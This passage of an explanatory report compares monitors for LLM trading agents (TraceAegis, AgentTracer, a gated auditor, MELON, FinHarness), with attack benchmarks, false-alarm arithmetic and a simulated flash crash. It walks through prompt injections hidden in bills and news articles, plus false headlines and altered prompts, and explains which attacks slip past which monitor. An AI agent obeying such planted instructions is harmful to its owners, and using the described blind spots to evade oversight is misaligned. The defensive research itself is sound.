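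The monitor first sorts the tools into levels, according to when the agent uses them in clean runs. Suppose a trading agent always starts with the portfolio reader, consults the price feed and the news feed in either order, and then sometimes places an order. The portfolio reader is on level 1, the two feeds share level 2, and the order tool is on level 3. The monitor then splits each run into short sequences that take one tool from each level:

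- portfolio reader → price feed → order tool
- portfolio reader → news feed → order tool

A run that reads the news before the prices produces the same two sequences, so it does not cause a false alarm. This is useful because uncompromised agents often vary their routine, as Khatchadourian found.

A language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurred as a rule. If the agent had sold shares after reports of a missed loan payment and after reports of an auditor's resignation, the rule for a sale would list both. The monitor first checks that every short sequence in a new run has occurred before, and second that the content of each sequence fits its rule. An order placed without reading the portfolio fails the first check. A sale prompted by news of a postponed speech passes the first check but fails the second.

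Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a clinic agent that directs patients to departments and on a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 clean traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained a new sequence of calls, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with slightly altered requests or results. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the clinic agent's 300 abnormal traces. DeepSeek-V3 caught 233 when it judged the traces without a profile. The published precision and accuracy imply about 10 false alarms on 300 clean traces, or roughly 3 percent.

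This result depended on splitting the runs into short sequences. Without splitting, the true-positive rate fell only from 96 to 90 percent, but the false-positive rate rose to about 49 percent by the same calculation. The choice of language model also made a large difference. Across both agents and five models, all of them now old, the true-positive rate ranged from 71 to 97 percent and the implied false-positive rate from about 1 to 36 percent.

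In a separate exercise, testers at a technology company attacked an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences, or 94.3 percent. That figure is reported without a false-positive rate.

This method suits the clinic and purchasing agents because both follow fairly fixed workflows. But a trading agent has to react to events that may be missing from its history, such as the first insolvency among its holdings. New traces also add relations between tools to the profile but never remove old ones, so if the training traces include a manipulated run, the monitor will treat that pattern as normal from then on.

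### Tracing an action back to its cause

A profile can show that a sale was unusual without showing which input caused it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the cause when it is a prompt injection. The method starts from an action that someone already considers suspicious and works back to the text that prompted it.

For example, an owner asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, and later notices a withdrawal to an unknown address. An instruction hidden in the bill had led the agent to register that address and send money there, in addition to paying the bill. An investigator could trace the withdrawal in five steps:

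1. Find the withdrawal in the log and go back to the last request the owner made before it. Only the entries in between need examining.
2. Draw a graph whose points are the request and every item that a tool returned or created, such as the bill and the registered address. A language model reads the agent's reasoning to work out which item led to which tool call, and each call becomes a link between points.
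3. Work out what the request allows. A table of common operations supplies details that the owner left out. Paying a bill involves opening it, for instance, and the bill may supply the payee and the amount but not new tasks.
4. Check each link's operation, target and conditions against what the request allows. The payment passes, but the registration and the withdrawal fail.
5. Follow the failed links backwards from the withdrawal. They lead to the registered address and then to the bill. Since the bill came from outside, the method reports a prompt injection and gives the log line where the bill entered the agent's context.

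Yao and colleagues took 300 logs of successful attacks from each of two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, and mixed them with 9,000 harmless tool calls from five months of ordinary use. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the method recognised 97.34 percent of the attacks as injections and found the exact log line in 94.17 percent. On a separate sample of 100 attacks, it found the line in 94. The best of seven alternatives found it in 76, and the coding agent Codex, working from the raw log, found it in 70.

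The remaining errors have two main causes. The language model sometimes misreads the reasoning and links a call to the wrong item, especially when the agent uses several names for the same thing. Agents also depart from requests for reasons unrelated to an attack, which adds failed links.

Yao and colleagues also checked the links in 100 clean logs. The method wrongly failed 13 of 369 legitimate steps, a false-positive rate of 3.52 percent. That rate excludes another 25 failed steps in which the agent had departed from the request without an attacker causing it. An owner looking for compromise would count those as false alarms, which raises the rate to 38 of 394, or 9.6 percent. A failed link leads to an accusation only if it lies on a path from outside text to the suspicious action. Yao and colleagues did not run the full method on clean logs, so the share of innocent runs it would blame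 on an injection is unknown.

The graph depends on the agent's written reasoning, which often omits what influenced the model. When Yao and colleagues linked calls chronologically instead, the method found the right line in 74 of 100 attacks, compared with 91 when it used the reasoning. An owner whose provider returns only a summary of the reasoning would probably get a result between these two.

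The method also works only if someone first notices the suspicious action. A withdrawal to a stranger is easy to notice, but a manipulated sale of 40 shares may never attract attention.

### A language model as auditor

In the monitor built by Zhang and colleagues, a set of rules called the gate checks every action before it takes effect, so nobody has to become suspicious first. The rules take little computation to run. Some apply to a single action, such as a command that deletes files. Others apply to a combination of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company.

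If a rule matches, a second language model audits the action. It receives the agent's task, the agent's most recent records and the reason the rule matched, and it returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. The monitor flags a run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, then blocks the pending action and stops the agent.

Another language model writes both the gate's rules and the auditor's instructions. It starts with one broad rule, studies the monitor's mistakes and proposes a revision. The program accepts the revision only if it increases

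J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C / C₀

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, C is the average number of tokens the audits use per run, and C₀ is that number under the starting rules. The original version had a TPR of 47.5 percent and an FPR of 5 percent, so J was 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds, the TPR was 95 percent, the FPR was 7.5 percent and token use had fallen by 54 percent, so J rose to about 0.83.

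Those figures come from the 80 runs used for tuning. The table shows the results on other runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks. The test set has 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, and the validation set has 41 unsafe and 33 safe ones.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action (test) | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
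| Untuned gate (test) | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate (test) | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |
| Tuned gate (validation) | 78.0% | 24.2% | 2.28 | 13,200 |

On the test set, the tuned gate used 69 percent fewer tokens than a full audit and raised half as many false alarms, but it missed more unsafe runs. The untuned gate sent most actions to the auditor and still caught only 37 percent of unsafe runs, so much of the later improvement probably came from better instructions to the auditor rather than better selection of actions.

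The false-positive rates of 5.9 and 24.2 percent represent 4 of 68 safe runs and 8 of 33. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to safe runs in the validation set that repeatedly received "suspicious" verdicts. The samples are small, so an owner should not rely on the lower rate alone. Together, the two sets had 12 false alarms in 101 safe runs, or about 12 percent.

The detection rate also needs correcting, because Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as alarms. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safety filter sometimes refused to process a trace that contained harmful material. Of the tuned gate's 59 detections, 14 depended on a refusal. Without those 14, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6 percent. Refusals would probably add few detections for a trading agent, because a manipulated share sale contains nothing that a safety filter would flag as harmful.

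The test runs may also have been easier than average. Zhang and colleagues kept only those that a rule-based checker and a language model had labelled the same way, and left out unsafe actions that the agent attempted but did not complete.

The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned gate missed. In five of them, the gate never sent the relevant action to the auditor. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log recorded only by number, so the gate had no information about which button the agent had pressed. In the other five runs, the auditor received the relevant actions but rated them as less serious than they were.

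Selecting actions to audit should be easier with a trading agent, since only a few of its tools can move money. The gate could send every order and withdrawal to the auditor. Detection would then depend mainly on the auditor's judgement.

### Running the task again without the request

An auditor has to judge whether an action fits the owner's request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces that judgement with an experiment that hides the request and reruns the same model on the same tool results. The leave-one-out replay, by contrast, keeps the owner's instructions and removes one input at a time.

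In a clean run, the agent's next action depends heavily on what the owner asked for. After a successful prompt injection, the action depends mainly on the text that contains the injected instruction:

P(next action | request, past actions, tool results) ≈ P(next action | tool results)

If the model makes the same tool call when the user's request is hidden, the call probably came from an instruction in the tool results.

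Suppose a news article contains an instruction to transfer the account's cash. The agent reads the article and proposes the transfer. Before the program carries it out, the monitor gives the model the same article with a neutral task, which is to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it. The model proposes the transfer again, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the article contains only news, the model writes a summary and makes no tool call, so nothing matches the original action and the monitor raises no alarm.

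The two calls may differ in wording, so the monitor converts each into a list of numbers, φ, that represents its meaning. It then calculates

similarity = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| × |φ(h)|)

where c is the call the agent proposed and h is a call from the masked run. Identical meanings give 1, and Zhu and colleagues raise an alarm above 0.8. The monitor also stores calls from earlier masked runs, because the original agent may do part of the owner's task before it follows the injected instruction.

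#### Results and limits of masked re-execution

Zhu and colleagues tested masked re-execution on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, which are paired with hidden instructions to create 629 attack cases. Across four kinds of injection against GPT-4o, the average attack success rate was 16.06 percent without a defence and 0.24 percent with masked re-execution. For the most effective kind, the rate fell from 51.03 to 0.95 percent, so the monitor stopped about 98 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

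The monitor flagged 9 of the 97 clean tasks, a false-positive rate of 9.28 percent. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues regard such requests as real security risks, but the owner of a payment agent might find the alarms a nuisance, because "pay the invoices in my inbox" is a similar request. With the monitor on, GPT-4o completed 68 percent of clean tasks, down from 80 percent. The method also doubles the number of model calls.

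Of 66 attacks that escaped detection across three models, 73 percent did so because they worked through the agent's written answer rather than a tool call. For example, the agent might talk its user into an expensive purchase. This gap matters less for an agent that trades by itself, because money leaves the account only through tool calls.

The published title calls the defence "provable". That refers to an extension that repeats the masked run with n different neutral tasks and averages the results. If a clean action has an average similarity of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the probability of a false alarm is at most

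exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.03 percent. It assumes that the hundred results are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from the same model reading the same text. Collecting them would also require a hundred extra model calls at every step.

*MetaPI* (2026) includes a version of the method that drops the matching call, stops the run and hides later tool results. *CausalArmor* looks for a passage that dominates the agent's next action and sanitises that passage. Its evaluation also uses AgentDojo and includes masked re-execution among the methods compared. But genuine news can also dominate a trading decision, a problem the leave-one-out replay shares.

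### Three versions of the 40-share sale

The invented 40-share trace shows what these differences mean for a trading agent. In each version below, the agent sells all 40 shares, which its owner approved only if the company's solvency is in doubt. The reason differs each time:

- False headline: the news feed reports that the company cannot repay its lenders, which is untrue.
- False position report: the portfolio reader shows 800 dollars in cash instead of 8,000, and the agent sells to raise money. There is no alarming news.
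- Altered prompt: an intruder has changed the rule to "sell after any bad news". The agent then reads a true report that the chief executive has postponed a speech.

The table shows which monitors could raise an alarm, judging by how each method works. Nobody has run the four monitors on such traces.

| Monitor | False headline | False position report | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Only if sales on insolvency news are new to it | Yes, if the agent has never sold to raise cash | Yes, if past sales followed only serious news |
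| AgentTracer | No | Yes, once someone questions the sale | Only if it has the approved prompt |
| Auditor of Zhang and colleagues | Unlikely | Possibly | Only if it has the approved prompt |
| MELON | No | No | No |

The false headline is the hardest case. The agent calls its usual tools, follows the owner's rule and receives no hidden instruction, so the sale meets every standard these monitors apply. TraceAegis might flag the sale if the agent had never seen a report of insolvency before, but it would flag a sale based on a true report for the same reason. The auditor might notice that the headline conflicts with the company's steady results, but the conflict would not prove the headline false. Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence, and in this case the evidence needed to show that the headline is false lies outside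 the trace.

With the false position report, the alarm depends on the owner's narrow instructions, which allow a sale over solvency concerns but not to raise cash. AgentTracer would find that the sale broke a condition and correctly trace the failed link to the portfolio reader's result, but it would label the cause a prompt injection. The auditor could flag the sale on the same grounds. If its records include both runs, it might also detect that the agent had 8,000 dollars in its previous run and has bought nothing since. These alarms might disappear if the owner's instructions allowed sales to raise cash, but comparing the balance with the broker's record would still reveal the false figure.

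TraceAegis has an advantage when an intruder alters the prompt, because it compares the agent's actions with its past behaviour, which the edit does not change. AgentTracer and the auditor compare actions with the owner's request, so if the log supplies the altered version, the sale looks authorised. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit by assuming that attackers cannot modify the original request.

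If AgentTracer were given the approved prompt, it would detect that the sale broke the rule, but it would trace the failed link back to the report about the postponed speech and wrongly identify a true and harmless news item as the cause. Removing that source would leave the altered prompt in place, so it makes sense to check the configuration's fingerprint before searching the inputs for the cause.

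MELON raises no alarm in any version. Its masked run hides the owner's instructions, whether approved or altered, and the tool results contain no commands, so the run would produce a summary of the portfolio and the news. MELON would be much more useful if the news article contained an instruction to sell, which is the attack it was designed for.

### Tests on financial tasks

Most of the results so far come from office work, clinics and software. The banking agent in AgentDojo accounts for 16 of the 97 tasks. Zhu and colleagues combine its results with those of the other three agents, so their figure of 0.24 percent doesn't show how well masked re-execution protects payments in particular. In addition, the banking attacks are prompt injections and involve no decisions about which shares to trade.

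*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a more specialised test with 31 financial workplaces, including lending, insurance, payments and securities. Each has a database that the agent can change, so an attack counts as successful only if it produces a forbidden change or another verifiable consequence. The benchmark has 856 attacks and 107 legitimate requests. Many of the attackers address the agent directly, for example by claiming authority or appealing to its sympathy.

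Without an added defence, average attack success rates ranged from 6.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50 percent for Qwen3-Max. In the five securities workplaces, they ranged from 2.9 to 53.7 percent. Yang and colleagues also tested three safety classifiers, including two versions of Meta's LLaMA Guard, and found no robust protection and a severe trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms. These classifiers look for dangerous content, whereas a trace monitor can also use the order of the agent's actions and the facts it has collected.

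#### A monitor for financial agents

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinHarness*, did test a trace monitor on FinVault. It belongs to the same family as the gated auditor. Fixed rules give every proposed action a risk score, sₜ, based on the user's request, the tool, its inputs and the facts collected so far. The monitor then adds up the scores of the last five steps:

sₜ₋₄ + sₜ₋₃ + sₜ₋₂ + sₜ₋₁ + sₜ > 1

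If the sum is above 1, GPT-4o audits the action. Otherwise, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini does. In one example, an attacker asks the agent to approve a 20-million-yuan invoice for a fake transaction, and each step scores 0.22. The sum is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after five, so the stronger model takes over. When the cheaper model audited every step, it let this attack through. FinHarness also shows the agent the warning signs it has found, and here the agent chose to refer the case to a person.

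The main test used 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests. GPT-4o-mini ran the agent in every case.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o audits every step | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness, auditor chosen by risk | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, GPT-4o audits every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| Adapted version of InferAct, an earlier monitor | 0.9% | 8.4% |

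InferAct stopped almost every attack, but the agent it protected approved fewer than one in ten legitimate requests. The standard FinHarness and a plain GPT-4o audit differed by only three attacks (16 against 19), which could easily be chance. Using GPT-4o for every FinHarness audit gave a clearer improvement, but required 646 calls to that model instead of 138. Even without a monitor, the agent approved only 41 percent of legitimate requests, so it poorly represents a product customers would use.

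Jia and colleagues also ran LlamaFirewall, a general-purpose set of guards. Its prompt-injection scanner flagged none of the 311 steps it checked in the attack cases. The attacks relied on false claims, forged documents and impersonation, and contained none of the typical wording the scanner was trained to recognise.

On a larger set of attacks, FinHarness did especially well against forged documents. Of 56 such attacks, 4 succeeded with FinHarness and 18 with the cheaper auditor alone. Of all the attacks in these tests, forged documents are the closest to information injection, because they can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. But one of FinHarness's rules raises the risk score when facts in the agent's records disagree. A short false headline may not trigger that rule, because it may not contradict anything the agent has read.

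FinHarness did worse than the cheaper auditor against direct injections. Across 24 cases, the attack success rate was 25 percent with FinHarness and 8.3 percent with the auditor, though Jia and colleagues ran each case only once. Most results for all these monitors come from fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew how a monitor worked would probably do better.

None of these monitors has been tested against false information fed to a trading agent. Wang and Saxena, and Yan and colleagues, fed agents such information, but only to measure how it affected the agents' trading. An owner therefore cannot infer from the detection rates above how often a monitor would catch a sale caused by a false headline.

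The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could give a trading agent false and genuine reports of insolvency, then run each monitor on both sets of traces to measure detections and false alarms together.

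## How many alarms would be false, and what should follow an alarm?

A monitor that does well in a test may raise almost only false alarms in use, because tests contain many attacks and everyday trading probably contains few. In the main test of the gated auditor built by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the runs were unsafe, and 94 percent of the auditor's alarms were correct. Its true-positive rate was 72.8 percent and its false-positive rate was 5.9 percent.

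Suppose a broker runs a monitor with those rates on 10,000 agent runs a day, one of which is compromised. The one is an invented figure, since nobody has measured how often real agents are attacked. On an average day, the broker can expect

true alarms = 1 × 0.728 ≈ 0.73

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.059 ≈ 590

About one alarm in 810 would be true. At five minutes each, reviewing the false alarms would take 49 hours of work a day, and the monitor would still miss more than a quarter of the compromised runs. The owner of a single agent that runs ten times a day would get about four false alarms a week. At the 24.2 percent false-positive rate that Zhang and colleagues measured on their validation set, the broker would get about 2,420 false alarms a day.

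For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate f would have to satisfy

9,999 × f = 0.728

which gives 0.0073 percent, or one false alarm in about 13,700 clean runs. That is roughly 800 times lower than 5.9 percent. It would also be hard to verify. A tester would need about 41,000 clean runs without a single false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low.

A larger share of alarms is true when one attack reaches many agents. If a false headline in a shared news feed compromised 100 of the 10,000 runs, the broker would get about 73 true alarms and 584 false ones, so one in nine would be true. A sudden cluster of alarms about the same company therefore deserves attention first, although real bad news could produce the same cluster.

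### When does a second signal help?

The broker could wait until several monitors flag the same run. If each has the rates above and their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

| Monitors that must agree | False alarms a day | True alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Most alarms would be true only with four monitors, which together would catch just 28 percent of attacks.

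Independence is also a generous assumption. With two monitors, the number of false alarms is

9,999 × 0.059 × q

where q is the chance that the second monitor flags a clean run that the first has already flagged. If the errors are independent, q is 0.059 and the result is 35. If both monitors tend to be suspicious of the same unusual but legitimate sales, q might be 0.5, which gives 295. If they always make the same mistakes, the second monitor removes no false alarms at all.

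Two language models that read the same trace are likely to make some of the same errors. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong.

A second signal is more useful if its errors have different causes from the first's. For example, a comparison with the broker's records doesn't depend on how alarming the news is. Suppose it finds a mismatch in 0.1 percent of clean runs, independently of the first monitor. Requiring both signals would then leave about 0.6 false alarms a day. If the attacker falsified the agent's cash balance, the comparison would almost certainly detect it, so more than half of the alarms would be true.

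But the same requirement would suppress every alarm about a false headline, because a false headline leaves the account records correct. A failed reconciliation should therefore raise an alarm by itself, and the broker should combine two signals only when both could detect the same kind of attack.

### Choosing a response

Since most alarms will be false, the first response should cost little. If p is the probability that an alarm is true, c the cost of responding to a false alarm and B the loss that the response prevents when the alarm is true, responding pays off if

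p × B > (1 − p) × c

With 810 false alarms for each true one, B has to be more than 810 times c. If looking up a second source costs one cent, it pays off when it prevents a loss of more than 8.10 dollars. Asking the owner for approval might cost 50 cents of their time, so it would have to prevent a loss of more than 405 dollars. A halt that costs 5 dollars in missed trades would have to prevent a loss of more than 4,050 dollars, which exceeds the 2,000 dollars at stake in the 40-share sale.

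The lookup also helps in deciding whether to ask for approval. Suppose all 590 false alarms concern genuine headlines, and a second source fails to confirm 90 percent of false headlines but only 10 percent of genuine ones. After the lookup, 59 false alarms and 0.66 true ones remain, or about 90 false alarms for each true one. Asking for approval then pays off if it prevents a loss of at least 45 dollars, so it makes sense for the 40-share sale.

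The table sets out five responses in order of severity.

| Response | What happens to the 40-share sale | Cost of a false alarm | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | The sale goes ahead and someone reads the trace later | Reading time | Not tested separately |
| Ask a second source | The order waits for a lookup | A short delay | Simulated market |
| Cap the order | The agent sells a few shares and the rest wait | Most of the sale may come too late | Only fixed position caps, in a simulated market |
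| Require approval | The owner confirms or rejects the order | A delay until the owner responds | Apparently none with trading agents |
| Halt the agent | The agent cannot place any order | Every trade missed during the halt | Simulated market |

Zhang and colleagues' monitor halts the agent as soon as it raises an alarm. They tested it on recorded runs, so their results show how often it would stop a harmless agent but not how much those stops would cost the agent's owner.

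### Order limits that depend on the evidence

An owner can also limit the damage without waiting for an alarm, by requiring stronger evidence for larger orders. For the account in the 40-share example, the limits might be:

| Total sold because of one claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Up to 250 dollars | One source |
| Up to 1,000 dollars | Two sources with separate origins |
| Up to 2,500 dollars | Confirmation from the company, or the owner's approval |

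With only the insolvency headline as evidence, the agent could sell at most 5 shares at 50 dollars. It would hold the other 35 until another source confirmed the report. The limit has to apply to the combined total of all orders based on one claim, or the agent could sell all 40 shares in eight orders of 5.

These limits don't require a monitor to recognise a false headline, which is the hardest case. But the program that sends orders has to enforce them, since a limit written into the model's prompt may fail if an attacker's text causes the model to ignore it. The program also has to link each order to the claim it depends on. The agent could name the claim, but its stated reasons may be incomplete, so any large order without a confirmed reason should be subject to the lowest limit.

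In their study of false news, Wang and Saxena suggest capping how much a position can change in one decision. In their backtest, an agent with $20,000 of buying power committed about $16,000 after each false item that pushed it to buy. A $2,500 cap would have prevented most of each purchase, though the false news would still have changed the decision.

Their study of 15 academic designs also recommends a second signal for large or urgent orders and stricter confirmation when few people are trading. Neither study tests limits based on both an order's size and the evidence for it.

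### Comparing defences at the same false-positive rate

Any defence can stop every attack by blocking every order, which is why Wang and Saxena want defences compared at a fixed false-positive rate.

To do this, a tester first runs the defence on a large set of genuine decisions and adjusts its threshold until it flags an agreed share of them, such as 0.1 percent. The tester then runs the attacks without changing the threshold. The remaining attack success rate is

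A × (1 − T)

where A is the attack success rate without the defence and T is the share of those successful attacks that the defence now stops. False news changed 62 percent of decisions in the main experiment by Wang and Saxena. If a defence stopped half of those attacks at the agreed threshold, the remaining rate would be 31 percent.

The same defence can look good or bad depending on the threshold for raising an alarm. Liu, Shou and colleagues' screening for tampered tool calls caught only about half as many plain injections when the false-positive rate was 1 percent instead of 6.7 percent. Even a 1 percent rate would mean 100 false alarms a day in the broker example.

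The test should also report results separately by what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12 percent when it would have bought. A defence tested mainly on agents that were about to buy would appear to stop attacks that would have failed anyway. The genuine decisions in the test should include enough that were based on true reports of arrests and insolvencies.

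### Which designs can halt without the model?

In FARSIGHT, a framework for rating trading agents, Wang and Saxena assessed 15 academic designs. Two people rated each published paper on nine measures. Four of these cover whether the agent notices a market crash early, reacts quickly, contains losses and recovers. No design earned full credit on any of the four, and designs received no credit in 39 of the 60 ratings.

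No paper describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

A control that a paper doesn't mention may still exist in the software, so Wang and Saxena also examined the seven designs with released code. None of the seven enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (an order that sells automatically when the price falls to a set level) outside the model. The code for one design, QuantAgent, lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

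The code audit relied on Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. The model had seen the ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its own. The audited programs lack loss limits, which is less surprising given that none of them can send an order to a broker. They are research prototypes, and anyone connecting one to a real account would need to add both an order tool and loss limits.

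#### Four hundred agents and one headline

Wang and Saxena wanted to estimate the harm caused by the missing controls, so they first measured how three 2026 models trade. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position of 300 shares under various market conditions. When the input included an unsourced report that a regulator was investigating the company, Luna sold in 77 percent of cases and the other two sold in every case. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

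The researchers then ran a simulated market in which agents bought and sold with the same probabilities as the models. It rests on these assumptions:

- There is one stock, whose true value stays at 100 dollars for the whole hour.
- Each agent holds 300 shares, decides once every 240 seconds and sells everything in one order.
- The false headline reaches each agent with a probability of 14 in 15, because 14 of the 15 designs read news.
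- Other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below 100, and sell at the same rate when it is above.
- Each share sold lowers the price slightly, and the effect grows up to fivefold when the price is volatile.

A rough calculation shows why the agents cause a crash. If 400 agents hold 120,000 shares and 14 in 15 of them sell within 240 seconds, they sell about 467 shares a second. The other traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below its true value, so they buy 467 only when the price is about 5.80 dollars too low. The simulated fall was larger, about 9.6 percent on average, probably because volatility increased the effect of each sale. A seller who sold 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6 percent.

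Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5 percent as a flash crash. With agents that traded like DeepSeek, the headline caused a crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 92 percent with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, a crash occurred in every run for all three models.

US exchanges have a trading pause meant to interrupt such falls. In the simulated version, the price must stay within 5 percent of its average over the past five minutes, and trading stops if the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds. The pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average and the limits fell along with the price.

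#### Adding the missing controls

Wang and Saxena tested three controls. An automatic halt, which doesn't call the model, freezes new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within 60 seconds. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent. The third lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

They also simulated two shocks without a false headline: a sale by a large investor and a crash like the one in US markets in May 2010. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

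| Controls | False headline | Large sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Together, the halt and hard limits prevented every crash caused by a headline, but the price still fell by 1.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Only the second source completely removed the headline's effect, and it did not help when the agents were reacting to prices.

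The second source worked so well partly because the simulation assumed it would never confirm the false report. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88 percent of runs crashed. No run crashed when the halt and hard limits were also active.

Leaving the check to the model's judgement gave mixed results. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions when shown the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 and a 2023 hoax about an explosion at the Pentagon, usually because the news was unconfirmed. But it sold every time on the fake Emulex press release. Gemini sold in 28 percent of decisions when the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama and in 96 percent when "the President" replaced his name. It probably recognised the version with his name as a famous hoax from its training data, which wouldn't help with a new one.

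The hard limits worked by stopping agents from trading. When the researchers instead used a conventional stop-loss that sold after a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered more. A stop-loss may be reasonable for one owner, but a broker that applied the same one to thousands of agents could make a crash worse.

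#### How far do these results apply?

The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on the assumptions. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and in a market five times deeper it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash. That is about 1 percent of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September, but they would all have to hold the same stock and react the same way.

Real agents also don't share a schedule. When each agent decided at its own interval of between 60 and 600 seconds, only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents crashed, but 97 percent of runs with 600 agents did. The halt and hard limits kept the price within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents in all 15 variations of the market that Wang and Saxena tried.

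In another check, Luna made each decision live in response to the simulated prices. With 200 agents, 9 of 10 runs crashed, the same number as with the measured probabilities. This supports using the simplified agents, but it does not test the simplified market, which the researchers did not calibrate to a real stock's order book.

### Missed news and provoked halts

An agent that waits for confirmation, or that cannot trade for ten minutes, may miss a chance to act on genuine news. Suppose the insolvency report in the 40-share example is true and the price falls from 50 to 20 dollars before a second source confirms it. Under the evidence limits, the agent would have sold 5 shares early, and the delay would cost 30 dollars on each of the other 35, or 1,050 dollars.

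If the report is false, selling those 35 shares and buying them back at 52 dollars would cost 70 dollars. On these figures, the limit saves money on average only if at least 15 in 16 such headlines are false, which is unlikely for an ordinary news feed.

The calculation tends to overstate the cost of the limit because it assumes that the agent could sell at 50 dollars if it didn't wait. Prices usually react to important news within seconds or minutes, so a slow agent often sells after most of the fall and loses less by waiting. Selling on a false report can also cost much more than 2 dollars a share if many agents sell together. In the headline runs with 400 agents, investors lost 5.2 percent of their holdings on average.

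Wang and Saxena also tested genuine news by lowering the stock's true value by 8 percent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value. These results are a good reason for a broker to halt many agents at once in a small market. They apply less to one agent with 40 shares of a large company, because selling those shares would barely affect the price.

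False halts interrupt normal trading. In a simulated hour without a shock, the halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times, because the agents' own trades sometimes moved the price enough to trigger it. At ten minutes each, 2.4 halts would block trading for up to 24 minutes of the hour. Requiring a larger price fall before a halt reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5, and the halt and hard limits still worked almost as well against all three shocks.

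Someone might also trigger a halt on purpose, to keep agents from selling before real bad news or to annoy owners until they switch the control off. The simulation did not include such an attacker. The risk is greater if a false post can trigger the halt, because publishing one costs almost nothing, while moving a share price takes money, especially in a large stock. A single unconfirmed post should therefore at most reduce the order limit, and a full halt should require stronger evidence, such as an abnormal price at the exchange or a mismatch with the broker's records.

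Halts should also end automatically unless someone finds a problem, and the owner should be able to trade by hand during a halt. The trace needs to record what triggered each halt. Repeated halts from the same source would then be a reason to investigate that source instead of turning off the protection.

### What do the rules require?

Brokers and trading firms must already have some controls of this kind for conventional trading software. According to Wang and Saxena, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The SEC's first case under this rule was against Knight Capital.

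The 2017 EU regulation that requires firms to reconcile their trading logs also requires them to check orders before they reach the market. Firms that trade by algorithm must have a kill function that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

Neither rule would have stopped the 40-share sale. The order would have passed a credit or capital check. A kill function cancels pending orders, but it can't reverse a completed sale.

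Firms may also have the rules without having extended them to AI. Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals in which the information company Wolters Kluwer found that 72 percent of banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

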